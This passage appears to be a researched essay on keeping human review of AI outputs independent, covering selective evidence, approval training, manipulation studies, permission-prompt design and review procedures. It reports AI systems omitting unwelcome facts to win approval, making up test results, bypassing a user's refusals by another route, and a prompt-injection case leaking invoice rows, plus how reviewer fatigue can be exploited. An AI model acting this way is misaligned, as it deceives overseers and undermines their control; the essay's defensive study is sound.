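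Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Among 100 defendants, the judge then convicts all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent.

| Result | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
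|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Clears the defendant | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Half of the defendants with an incriminating result are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows only 30% are guilty. The prosecutor has told no lies and hidden no results, and the judge knows that he designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

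She is also no more accurate than before. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about the 70 innocent defendants. With the investigation, she correctly convicts 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is still right about 70. The investigation does provide information, since it clears 40 people with certainty. But the prosecutor has designed it so that just enough innocent people look guilty to cancel out the benefit to her.

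Knowing how the prosecutor investigates therefore protects the judge from doing worse than she would with no evidence, but it doesn't get her good evidence. To get better evidence, she could order her own tests or demand stronger proof. If she convicted only when the probability of guilt was at least 90%, the prosecutor's best investigation would incriminate all 30 guilty defendants and only about three innocent ones. She would then convict about 33 people and be right in about 97 cases out of 100. In general, the highest conviction rate the prosecutor can achieve is the share of guilty defendants divided by the probability the judge requires (0.3 / 0.5 = 60% and 0.3 / 0.9 ≈ 33%). Demanding stronger proof works only if the prosecutor knows the judge's standard in advance and expects her to keep to it.

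A judge who doesn't know how the prosecutor selected the evidence can do much worse. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and she believes that his investigation incriminates every guilty defendant but only one innocent defendant in ten. After an incriminating result, she would put the probability of guilt at 30 / (30 + 7), or about 81%. In fact, the prosecutor keeps looking until he finds something incriminating, which he can do for anyone with enough effort. She convicts all 100 defendants and is right 30 times. If she had ignored the evidence and acquitted everyone, she would have been right 70 times.

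To avoid this, the judge needs to know which tests the prosecutor ran and how often each would incriminate an innocent person. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose important evidence that favours the accused, but a prosecutor can avoid running a test that he expects to favour the accused. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that letting the prosecutor withhold results would not change the outcome if the judge knows which investigation he carried out and he can't fake the results. She could treat a missing result as bad news for his case. A list of the checks an AI ran may therefore protect a reviewer better than a guarantee that every statement in its summary is true.

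Oversight usually differs from the courtroom example because most of an AI's proposals are fine. Suppose 80 of every 100 payments are sound and the employee approves any payment she thinks is more likely sound than not. She would approve all 100 without any evidence, so an agent built to maximise approvals would do best to tell her nothing useful. If she required 95% certainty, the same agent could get at most 84 payments approved (0.80 / 0.95), and only by letting her identify about 16 of the 20 bad ones. High standards can therefore force an AI to provide better evidence. But a reviewer who refuses everything unproven may delay a lot of good work, and in practice an agent may not adapt its summaries to her standards at all.

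### Does manipulation require intent?

An AI's summaries can work in the same way as the prosecutor's, but without anyone having planned it. Klenk gives the example of software that tries out several designs for a web page and automatically keeps the most effective one. That design may make it hard to cancel a subscription, even though the owner only asked for more sales.

Training an AI on human approval can teach it to mislead reviewers. Developers show people a model's outputs and adjust the model to produce more of what those people approve. People approve correct answers, but also wrong answers they don't recognise as wrong, so the training rewards a convincing error as much as a correct answer. If raters preferred payment summaries without awkward facts, a model could learn to leave out changes to bank details, even though no one, and perhaps nothing in the model, planned to deceive.

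In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported that, after training on human feedback, language models were better at convincing people who had only a few minutes to check an answer, but no better at the tasks themselves. People also accepted more of the models' wrong answers. Those models are now old, so the experiment is better evidence that the problem can arise than of how serious it is today.

Newer work suggests that the problem doesn't necessarily grow as models improve. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 situations, giving each model an objective hidden from the AI-simulated user it talked to. Another AI then scored each conversation for 15 manipulative strategies. The four models that scored highest for manipulation were all among the five most capable models for which the researchers had general ability ratings. The fifth, GPT-5.4, scored significantly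 lower. Yue and colleagues suggest that its later training or safety constraints may explain the difference, but they didn't test this, and the experiment can't isolate the effect of training on approval.

Susser and colleagues' definition requires intent, as do Renzo's and most versions of the trickery account. By these definitions, a summary that approval training produced without intent is not manipulation. Klenk's account can count it as manipulation because he allows a system's function to substitute for intent. If approval training selected the summary for its effect on raters, its function was to win approval rather than to reveal reasons.

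Whether manipulation should require intent depends on what the word is used for. Punishing a developer should require showing that they meant to mislead reviewers, or at least knew about the problem and did nothing. But there is no reason to wait for proof of intent before protecting reviewers, because the missing bank details are equally dangerous without it. Training the model to avoid outputs that people label manipulative may not be enough. As Klenk notes, this depends on people's ability to spot manipulation, and approval training causes trouble precisely when they can't.

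### Measuring manipulation and its effects

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tried to measure manipulative behaviour separately from its results. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided imaginary money between a safe and a risky investment fund, or compared two invented food supplements.

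About a third of the participants read a set of cards. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. For half of this second group, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. For the rest, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. The researchers recorded whether participants' views moved towards the goal and whether participants acted on those views, for example by agreeing to sign a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

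The researchers also used an AI to look for eight manipulative cues in the conversations about public policy, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, false promises, and pressure to conform. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when it was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. A goal alone may therefore be enough to produce some manipulative behaviour.

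The instructions more than tripled the share of responses with cues but made no detectable difference to people's policy views or actions. Both versions of the model influenced people more than the cards did. Results in the other areas were mixed. In finance, the instructions to manipulate led more people to strengthen their existing preferences, but did not lead more people to change their minds or invest their bonus. In health, the instructions led more people to change their minds.

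Akbulut and colleagues found that people were less likely to move towards the model's goal in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs where it cast doubt on their surroundings or disparaged other people. The researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. The direction of causation is also unclear, because the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

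Yue and colleagues found a much closer link between manipulation and its effects, with a correlation of −0.89 between the total manipulation score and how well the simulated user resisted. But they calculated this from 65 averages, one for each model in each type of situation, and averages can make a relationship look much tighter than it is in single conversations. Versions of GPT-4o also both played the user and judged the conversations, and a simulated user may give in to tactics that would annoy a person. The study with real people is better evidence, and it suggests that counting manipulative cues is a poor way to predict their effect.

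Neither result provides much evidence about the payment case. The agent in that case uses none of the eight cues, so it would get a perfect score. Akbulut and colleagues also gave one-sided information to every group, including the people who read the cards, so they could not measure the effect of leaving out the other side.

Their participants were members of the public, not reviewers. They were forming their own opinions, mostly on questions with no correct answer, and nobody had asked them to find an AI's mistakes. An experienced reviewer with access to the records might be harder to influence, while one who has to clear 200 requests a day might be easier. The results also differed between countries, particularly between India and the other two, which is another reason not to assume they apply to reviewers.

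### Questions for an auditor

An auditor can't tell from a suggestion's wording alone whether it is manipulative. Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or a fair reminder. But the accounts suggest questions an auditor could investigate.

1. What did the AI find, and what did it leave out? The auditor needs a record of the checks it ran, including those with unwelcome results.
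2. Could the reviewer easily have found out how the AI chose what to show? "Easily" should mean in the time the reviewer actually has.
3. Did the suggestion leave the reviewer with a false belief, or draw attention away from what mattered most? One way to find out is to ask reviewers what they think the AI checked.
4. Did reviewers approve things against their own better judgement? Repeated requests and unusually quick approvals late in a shift would be reasons to ask.
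5. What were the designers trying to achieve, and what did the training reward? If they chose between two summaries by comparing approval rates, they were selecting for approval whether or not they thought of it that way.
6. What would the AI have shown if its task had been to give the best reasons on both sides? The auditor could give it that task for the same cases and compare the results.

The statistical tests can then establish whether the suggestion changed reviewers' decisions and whether it made them better at finding errors. These effects can differ from what the suggestion was intended to do, since an attempt at manipulation may fail and an honest summary may lead reviewers to bad decisions.

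The accounts agree about an agent whose designers told it to win approvals by hiding bad news, but they disagree about several cases that are probably more common. The table gives one reasonable reading of how each account would classify those cases.

| Case | Hidden influence | Faulty state of mind | Subverting reason | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers tell the agent to win approvals, and it leaves out the bank details | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
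| The same, but the screen says it lists only reasons to approve | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes |
| The agent openly resubmits a refused payment until the employee gives in | No | If she acts against her better judgement | Probably | Yes |
| Approval training leads the agent to leave out the bank details, though nobody planned it | No | No | No | Yes |
| A designer leaves them out in the honest belief that they don't matter | No | Depends on whose standard counts | No | No |

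In the last two cases, the employee could see the same screen and approve the same fraudulent payment. An auditor could tell the cases apart only by learning how the summary came about, and the company would have to fix the screen either way.

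## What would the query rules require of an AI's message, and where do they not fit?

The coding rules are a useful model for fixing such a screen, and six of them also apply to messages from an AI. The last column shows whether each rule is based on experiments or mainly on the analogy with coders.

| Drafting rule | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Name the topic in the subject line, and no answer | "Likely error" gives a verdict before any evidence | Analogy |
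| Give the findings as found, each with its source | The reviewer can check them, and may draw the right conclusion where the AI did not | Experiments |
| Include findings that point the other way, and list the checks made | True statements mislead if the AI leaves out what contradicts them | Experiments on missing facts, analogy for the list of checks |
| Don't urge, and don't mention what the AI or its owner would gain from approval | That gain has no bearing on whether the output is right | Analogy, with indirect support from experiments |
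| Offer each answer the findings support, plus "other" and "cannot tell" | Disagreeing should not take extra work, and nobody should have to guess | Experiments on the effort of disagreeing, analogy for the extra options |
| Leave every answer unselected | Approving should take a decision | Experiments, with mixed results |

The support for the rule against urging comes from research on phone apps. *SCOPE* (2026) cites research in which people were 12% more likely to grant an app a permission when it gave a reason. Good reasons ought to persuade people, so this finding is not an argument against giving them. But it doesn't show whether the reasons helped anyone tell a sensible request from a bad one. *SCOPE* also cites a study that found misleading, vague or incentivising wording in real iPhone tracking requests.

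The evidence on pre-selected answers comes from cookie banners. Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021), in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, showed 228 people eight made-up news sites that asked to track them. Most people agreed whether or not "Agree" was already selected. In a second experiment, with 255 people, pre-selecting the refusal made people more likely to refuse. A default may matter most when it goes against habit. If so, removing a pre-selected "approve" will have little effect on reviewers who approve everything anyway, though it is very easy to do.

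A "cannot tell" button has to send the case on for further handling, such as to a second reviewer, because otherwise it gives overseers a quick way to get rid of hard cases.

### A flag on a possibly false answer

Coders send a clinical validation query when a diagnosis in the record seems to lack support. In an example from AHIMA and ACDIS, a physician has written "acute respiratory failure", but the patient was breathing 12 times a minute without using extra muscles. The coder lists these findings in the query and asks the physician to clarify the patient's respiratory status. The physician can rule out the diagnosis, confirm it with further evidence, or give another explanation.

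An AI that flags a sentence in another AI's answer is in much the same position. Here is an invented flag that breaks all six rules:

> LIKELY ERROR: wrong opening date
>
> This answer gives the wrong year. The Calder Street Museum opened in 1989, not 1987. Rejecting the answer now will keep a false statement out of the training data and bring you closer to today's target.
>
> - Reject (already selected)
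> - Keep

Rewritten, it might read:

> Item 57: opening year of the Calder Street Museum
>
> Statement in the answer: "The museum opened to the public in 1987."
>
> "We opened our doors in May 1989." (museum website, history page)
>
> "The mayor opened the first gallery to visitors yesterday." (local newspaper, 13 June 1987)
>
> Checked: the museum's website and the newspaper's archive. Not checked: council records.
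>
> Is the statement accurate?
>
> - Accurate
> - Inaccurate
> - Other (please specify)
> - Cannot tell from this evidence

The newspaper report matters most. Perhaps one gallery opened in 1987 and the whole museum two years later, which would make the answer defensible. A reviewer who saw only the first version would have had no reason to consider this possibility.

In the medical example, the physician can rule out the diagnosis with a click but has to write down evidence to confirm it, which makes rejection easier. This imbalance is not worth copying, so "accurate" and "inaccurate" take the same effort in the new flag.

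If reviewers receive this form only for doubtful sentences, they will learn to take its arrival as a sign that something is wrong, even with the neutral subject line. The organisation could send some unflagged sentences in the same form, but reviewers would then spend time on sentences that nobody doubts.

### A request to delete files

Agents often ask for permission by showing the command they want to run. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give an example from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A user had asked it to replace one word in a file, and Codex asked to run a chain of commands. The user could approve and choose not to be asked again about `sed -i`, an editing command. The prompt did not show that the effect would be a change to one line of text.

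The researchers analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and identified uninformative prompts as a cause in 31 of them. Deletion made up 39% of the operations in the reports of actual harm or demonstrated attacks. In the cases where the researchers could tell whether the user could recover, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. People are more likely to report disasters than near misses, so these figures don't show how often agents cause damage.

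An agent's description of a command can also be sincere and wrong. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and wiped the user's home directory, because the computer treats that symbol as the directory's name. A request should therefore take its list of affected files from the file system. Zhong and colleagues went further and built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The user can then review what a command did instead of a prediction of what it will do. This doesn't work for everything. For example, if an agent reads a password, nobody can undo that.

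Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide what to let an AI agent do. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a quarter said they focus on the command or title. About 69% said they were less likely to allow a deletion than other actions, and 67% said they were less likely to allow something that didn't fit the task. These are self-reports, and they probably make the respondents look more careful than they are. Salerno and colleagues recommend that requests show whether the user can undo an action, and how.

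*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of a prompt's content. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, then ask permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request itself seems wrong.

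Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four displays.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The user's instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
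| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

In the example, reviewers saw a combined statement that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass those rows to the auditor. The statement did not describe this as a violation. The improvement from the third display to the fourth could be chance, since the estimated effect ranges from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more.

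Between the first display and the last, c fell from 0.75 to 0.19, meaning people became more willing to refuse. Their d′ rose from about 1.26 to 1.77, so they probably also got better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones, but with only 20 people per display, this gain falls just short of statistical significance.

Now suppose a user has told an agent: "Free some disk space, but keep anything I can't rebuild." The agent asks:

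> Clean up temporary files?
>
> I need to run `rm -rf build cache exports` to finish the job. This is safe and will free 14 GB.
>
> - Yes (already selected)
> - Yes, and don't ask again for `rm`
> - No

A version that follows the rules is longer:

> Request 18: deletion of three folders in the project "atlas"
>
> Your instruction: "Free some disk space, but keep anything I can't rebuild."
>
> Command: `rm -rf build cache exports`
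>
> Effect: permanently deletes 212 files (14.0 GB). They will not go to the wastebasket.
>
> - exports: 12 files, 0.3 GB. Last changed on 5 March. No copy found in Git or in the backup of 3 March.
> - build: 180 files, 9.1 GB. Running the build again would recreate them.
> - cache: 20 files, 4.6 GB. The program would download them again.
>
> Source: file system and backup records, read just now. Not checked: cloud storage and other computers.
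>
> What should happen?
>
> - Delete all three folders
> - Delete build and cache, and keep exports
> - Back up exports, then delete all three folders
> - Delete nothing, and don't try another way of deleting these files
> - Other (please specify)
> - Cannot tell (nothing happens until someone has looked at the files)

The first version called all the files temporary, which was false for 12 of them. It also let the user choose only between losing those 12 files and freeing no space. The long refusal in the new version addresses a problem that one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described. After he refused several requests, his agent carried on by another route, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits he had set.

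The new message departs from the coding rules in two ways. First, it mentions the 14 GB, which is a benefit of approving. Someone deciding whether to delete files has to know what the deletion is for, whereas a physician can diagnose a patient without knowing how much the diagnosis pays. The ban should therefore cover benefits to the agent or its maker, but not the purpose of the task. Second, the message lists the irreplaceable files first, which favours caution. Many people skim, so the one line that could change the decision shouldn't be at the bottom. Using the same order in every request would at least stop an agent from choosing the order to suit itself.

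### What good wording leaves unsolved

People approve many unwanted actions even when the prompt is plain and contains no recommendation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. Each prompt described the action in everyday words, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

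The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones. Thirty of them let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, and excluding that action lowers the share to 32%. Still, 12 of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch.

These people could distinguish the two kinds of action fairly well. They refused about 60% of the overreaching actions and 6% of the necessary ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.66. Some approvals may have been sincere, and no real money or data was at stake. But people in another group approved 24 of 56 requests for kinds of action they had said beforehand the assistant should never take.

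That group had set standing rules before the day began and saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had marked "ask me first". They approved 66.8% of the overreaching requests that reached them, although the wording was the same. The comparison is imperfect because their rules had already settled some cases, but it suggests that the procedure around a prompt can matter as much as its text.

### Where the analogy fails

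A medical coder sends queries to a clinician who knows more than the coder does. AHIMA and ACDIS consider it inappropriate to query a clinician who was not directly involved in the patient's care, and they would not send a question about a skin ulcer to a kidney specialist. A physician who receives a query can interpret a bare finding such as "heart rate of 120", but many people who now use AI agents don't know what `rm -rf` means. An AI that strictly followed the ban on interpretation would show them the command without explaining it.

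The rule therefore needs loosening for AI. A message may state the consequence of a finding ("permanently deletes 212 files") if the reviewer can check that it follows, but it should not give a verdict ("safe"). The rule about whom to ask fits AI better. If a colleague made the files in the exports folder, the agent should ask that colleague. Sometimes nobody available knows enough to judge, and then whoever is asked can only guess, even if the message is perfectly neutral.

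Coders also have a known motive, so an auditor knows to look for bias towards the best-paid diagnosis. An AI may have learnt to seek approval, it may have no consistent bias, or, in the worst case, it may have an aim that nobody has noticed. An auditor who doesn't know which way a message might be biased has to test for influence in every direction.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a test of 14 models that found manipulative patterns in about half of conversations, so the worry is plausible. Warning reviewers probably won't be enough, because people who recognise a manipulative design still report being influenced by it.

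The physician is also protected because the coder quotes laboratory results that someone else produced. Reviewers of AI may lack this protection, since an agent may have written the files and logs it cites. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted to the harm, it gave a false account in 11%, for example by making up test results. Hossain and colleagues took the facts in their fullest display from a separate recorder that the agent could not alter. Without a similar safeguard, an agent that gives "findings with their source" may be citing only its own account.

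An AI's message can also be more urgent than a coding query, which can usually wait until the patient leaves hospital. An agent may be seconds away from wiping a disk. "Stop: this command will delete your home directory" breaks several of the rules, but it is the right message. Such a warning is defensible if the harm would be serious and hard to reverse, and if the reviewer can check the claim afterwards. These warnings also have to be rare, or people will start ignoring them. Where possible, software should pause the action first to leave time for a neutral message.

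The hardest problem for the query rules is omission. If the rewritten deletion request left out the words "No copy found in Git or in the backup of 3 March", its subject line would still be neutral, every finding would still have a source, and the user could still choose among six answers. But the user would be missing the most important fact. The shortest prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment also left out important information. It contained nothing false, yet people who saw it approved more than half of the unsafe requests.

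As with coders' queries, an auditor can't spot a missing fact from the message alone, so the organisation has to log everything the AI looked at and compare a sample of messages with that log. The missing fact may also lie many steps back. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the combined statement and 7 of 30 with the plain log.

A system can also act without sending the reviewer a request. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking, and the user could prevent this only by blocking the tool. Creating a draft is harmless enough, but rules for writing messages can't help when the system doesn't send one.

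### When an AI should give its recommendation

All six rules keep the AI's own conclusion out of the message, which withholds useful evidence when the AI is often right. By the same arithmetic as for the ideal reviewer, an AI that is right 92% of the time is right in about 79% of its disagreements with a reviewer who is right 75% of the time. But on the fact-checker's least certain sentences, where it was right 60.5% of the time and single raters were right 67.3% of the time, it would be right in only about 43% of its disagreements with them.

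Leaving out the recommendation may not hide it, because the AI chose which findings to show, and an experienced reviewer can often guess from them what it would recommend. If the recommendation is stated openly, an auditor can at least compare it with the outcome. A reviewer who can't interpret the evidence may also have no better basis for a decision than the recommendation.

In the fact-checking experiment, however, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did worse than chance when the AI was wrong. A recommendation is therefore defensible only under certain conditions. The review must aim for the best decision in the case at hand, because the AI's opinion contaminates a review meant to grade the AI or catch its mistakes. The reviewer must see the AI's measured accuracy on cases of the same kind. The evidence has to stay on the screen, and rejecting the recommendation should take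 no more work than accepting it. The organisation should also keep testing reviewers with planted errors.

These conditions rest partly on experiments and partly on judgement, since no study described here tested them together. The agent should choose its accuracy figure carefully. On the deletion request, it might add: "Recommendation: delete build and cache, and keep exports. Auditors agreed with 94% of 300 earlier recommendations." But if auditors agreed with only 70% of the 40 that involved files without a backup, the user needs that figure instead.

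## How can the review process keep judgement independent?

An organisation can protect reviewers' judgement through its choices about when they see the AI's answer, how many items they get, who else looks at the same item and what happens after a refusal. These choices matter because good wording can't help a reviewer who has 300 messages to get through, or who saw the AI's answer before forming a view. Most of these protections take staff time.

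### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

In judge-first review, the reviewer records a decision, then sees the AI's and may revise their own. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested an early version with 199 Americans, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to answer alone, click a button to ask for the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds.

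When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately chose the wrong ingredient it suggested 64% of the time, compared with 48% across the three versions that delayed the suggestion. Those three didn't differ significantly, so the result is not specific to the version in which people judged first. In the same cases, 49% of answers were right without any AI, 27% with a delayed suggestion and 8% with an immediate one. The delay recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost with an immediate suggestion. Across all the meals, delaying the suggestion made almost no difference to accuracy (57% against 56%), and participants found the delayed versions more complex.

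The benefit also went mostly to people who enjoy thinking hard. *AI Watchdog* cites a later study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three interventions of this kind failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy thinking hard. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* says users may also give up on such systems, at least in routine work.

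*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Dong Yan, 2026) reports the best recent result in favour of judging first. Trainee teachers at a Chinese university chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in each of 12 classroom scenarios. In half of the scenarios, the AI's recommendation contained a deliberate error. The table shows how often both choices matched those of an expert panel.

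| AI's recommendation | Judged first | Saw the recommendation first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Sound | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Judging first gained 16 points when the advice was bad and lost one when it was good. If both figures are accurate, judging first is better overall whenever the AI is wrong more than about 6% of the time. But the one-point estimate is very uncertain, and the true loss could be around ten points. In that case, the AI would have to be wrong more than a third of the time for judging first to be better overall.

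*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which doctors did no better when they gave their own opinion before seeing the AI's. Seventy American physicians worked through difficult cases with a version of GPT-4. Those who saw its opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which was statistically significant. Among physicians who followed the instructions, those in the AI-first group were also about a minute and a half faster per case.

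These results are compatible. Half of the advice in the teachers' trial was deliberately wrong, whereas the AI in the doctors' trial scored close to 90% on its own, compared with 75% for the doctors. When the AI is that accurate, most changes of mind are improvements, so a procedure that makes people hold on to their first answer brings little benefit.

People seem to stick with their own answer more when they are confident in it. In an exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles and then saw an AI's answer. When the two answers differed, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching by about 42%, whether or not the AI was right. This estimate adjusts for who was right, so the effect isn't explained entirely by confident people being right more often.

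The doctors' trial also exposed an easily avoided mistake. Physicians who went first pasted their answers into the AI, which was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen them, so its second opinion partly repeated the doctor's. The AI should therefore finish its analysis before the reviewer starts, or at least without access to the reviewer's answer.

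Judging before seeing the AI's output works better for verdicts and labels than for drafts, because a reviewer can't assess a summary without reading it. The reviewer can still read the source first and note the two or three facts that any acceptable summary must contain, which should help them catch omissions. Similarly, before reading an agent's request, the reviewer can write down what the agent may not do.

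### Revealing information in stages

Forensic science has a stricter version of the same idea. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint on a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that examiners had partly reasoned backwards from Mayfield's clear prints, marking features in the blurred one that they would probably not have marked otherwise.

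Linear sequential unmasking, which Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed in 2015, is designed to prevent this. The examiner first studies only the mark from the crime scene, records its features and notes how confident they are in each. They see the suspect's print only after that. They can then revise a limited number of the features they were unsure of, but none that they recorded with high confidence. The original notes stay on file. The method allows some changes, although a ban would be simpler, because a clear print can legitimately help an examiner interpret a smudge.

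An AI-assisted review could show the reviewer the material first, then the AI's findings with their sources, and finally the AI's verdict. The reviewer would record a judgement after seeing the material and update it after each later stage. Reviewers should be able to change even confident judgements, because the AI may have found a decisive fact they lacked. But anyone who reverses a confident judgement should have to name the finding that changed their mind, and a colleague should look at the case.

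The evidence for staging AI advice is mixed. In an experiment with online shopping reviews, *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries influenced people most when they came first, and much less after people had read the customers' own reviews. This supports showing the source material before the AI's account of it. But *From Text to Trust* (2025) found no significant change in accuracy or reliance when people received an AI's analysis piece by piece instead of all at once. Dividing up the analysis is different from asking people to judge before they read it, and may add clicks without any benefit.

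The evidence from forensic laboratories isn't much better. Researchers have shown repeatedly that irrelevant context can sway examiners, but there is less evidence that revealing case information in stages makes real casework more accurate.

### Two reviewers, one without the AI's view

A second reviewer who sees the first reviewer's work tends to leave errors uncorrected, as Statistics Sweden found with census coders. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for mammograms. Four radiologists each reviewed images from 220 women on which a first reader, either another radiologist or an AI, had marked suspicious areas. The first readers had missed a cancer in 52 of the 1,760 readings, and the second readers found only 20 of these. They dismissed about half of the first readers' false alarms.

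Second readers corrected errors more often when they knew that the first reader was an AI (in 19.1% of readings) than when they didn't know (13.6%). They were also more willing to overturn an AI's mistake than a colleague's. But final accuracy was still lower after an AI's first reading (80.8%) than after a radiologist's (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms. The AI's maker took part in the study.

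It makes sense to have one reviewer work with the AI and another without it, and to send their disagreements to a third person. Suppose that a reviewer who sees the AI's answer misses 60% of its errors, and one who doesn't see it misses 40%. If they missed errors independently, 24% would get past both (0.6 × 0.4). If the second reviewer missed only errors that the first had also missed, 40% would get past both, and the first reviewer would add nothing. The real figure is probably in between, because errors that are hard for one person to spot are usually hard for another.

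Having a third person arbitrate doesn't solve this problem. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, points out that arbitration can correct an AI's errors only when the human readers don't share them. If both readers agree with the AI's mistake, nobody asks for arbitration.

Double review at least doubles the number of judgements, so few organisations could use it for everything, but it is worth considering where a single missed error does serious harm. The second judgement will lose most of its value unless the reviewers record their decisions before they talk to each other.

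### Some items with no AI help

Giving reviewers a random share of the items without suggestions provides the unaided baseline for a withholding test. The selection must be random because reviewers who could choose would probably take the easy items.

The second use is to keep people in practice. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced an AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so different patients or heavier workloads could explain some of the fall. If the AI was the cause, the doctors had become worse at the task on which they were supposed to check it.

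Nobody seems to know how much unaided practice is enough to prevent this, so one item in ten is a guess. Unaided review loses less of the AI's help than it seems to. Once the reviewer has decided, software can compare that decision with the AI's and send disagreements to a colleague, so the AI still contributes without influencing the first judgement.

### Limits on volume

More review can make a system less safe if it exhausts the reviewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) illustrates this by simulating an agent that proposes 125 actions, most of them risky or ambiguous. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. After that, the chance of a correct decision falls by two percentage points with each request, to a minimum of 20%.

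When the reviewer had to check every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. The best policy sent the reviewer 64% of the actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, including some the reviewer never saw. Both rates are far too high, partly because the software that chose which actions to send was poor at recognising danger.

An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action behind 50 routine ones. If the software sends 88% of routine actions for approval, the reviewer handles 44 requests before the malicious one. That makes it the 45th, 20 past the limit, and the chance of wrongly approving it is about 40%. If the software sends only 26%, the reviewer has handled 13 requests and is still fresh.

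Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue and did not measure it, so an organisation can't use the simulation to find its own limit. Few would dispute that tired people make more mistakes, but a reviewer who recovers after lunch, or who slows down for anything unusual, would do much better than the simulated one. Users of Claude Code approve nearly all requests to run commands yet reject many plans, so approval fatigue may not carry over from one kind of decision to another.

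Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists in Germany's national screening programme reading hundreds of images a week. Most of these images show no sign of cancer. An organisation can look for the limit on how many items its reviewers can check carefully by comparing how many planted errors they catch early and late in a shift. It also has to decide whether items above that limit will wait or go through unreviewed and be recorded as such. If it does neither, reviewers will work faster, and its records will show that a person checked everything.

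### Reasons for agreeing, and limits on asking again

Many systems ask for a reason only when the reviewer rejects the AI's answer, which makes agreement the easier choice. Kaiser's query to a physician about atherosclerosis did the same. Asking for a reason either way removes the difference in effort, but reviewers can also copy the AI's reason. In the teachers' trial, everyone had to choose a reason as well as a plan. Those who saw the misleading recommendation first still chose both its plan and its reason 47% of the time.

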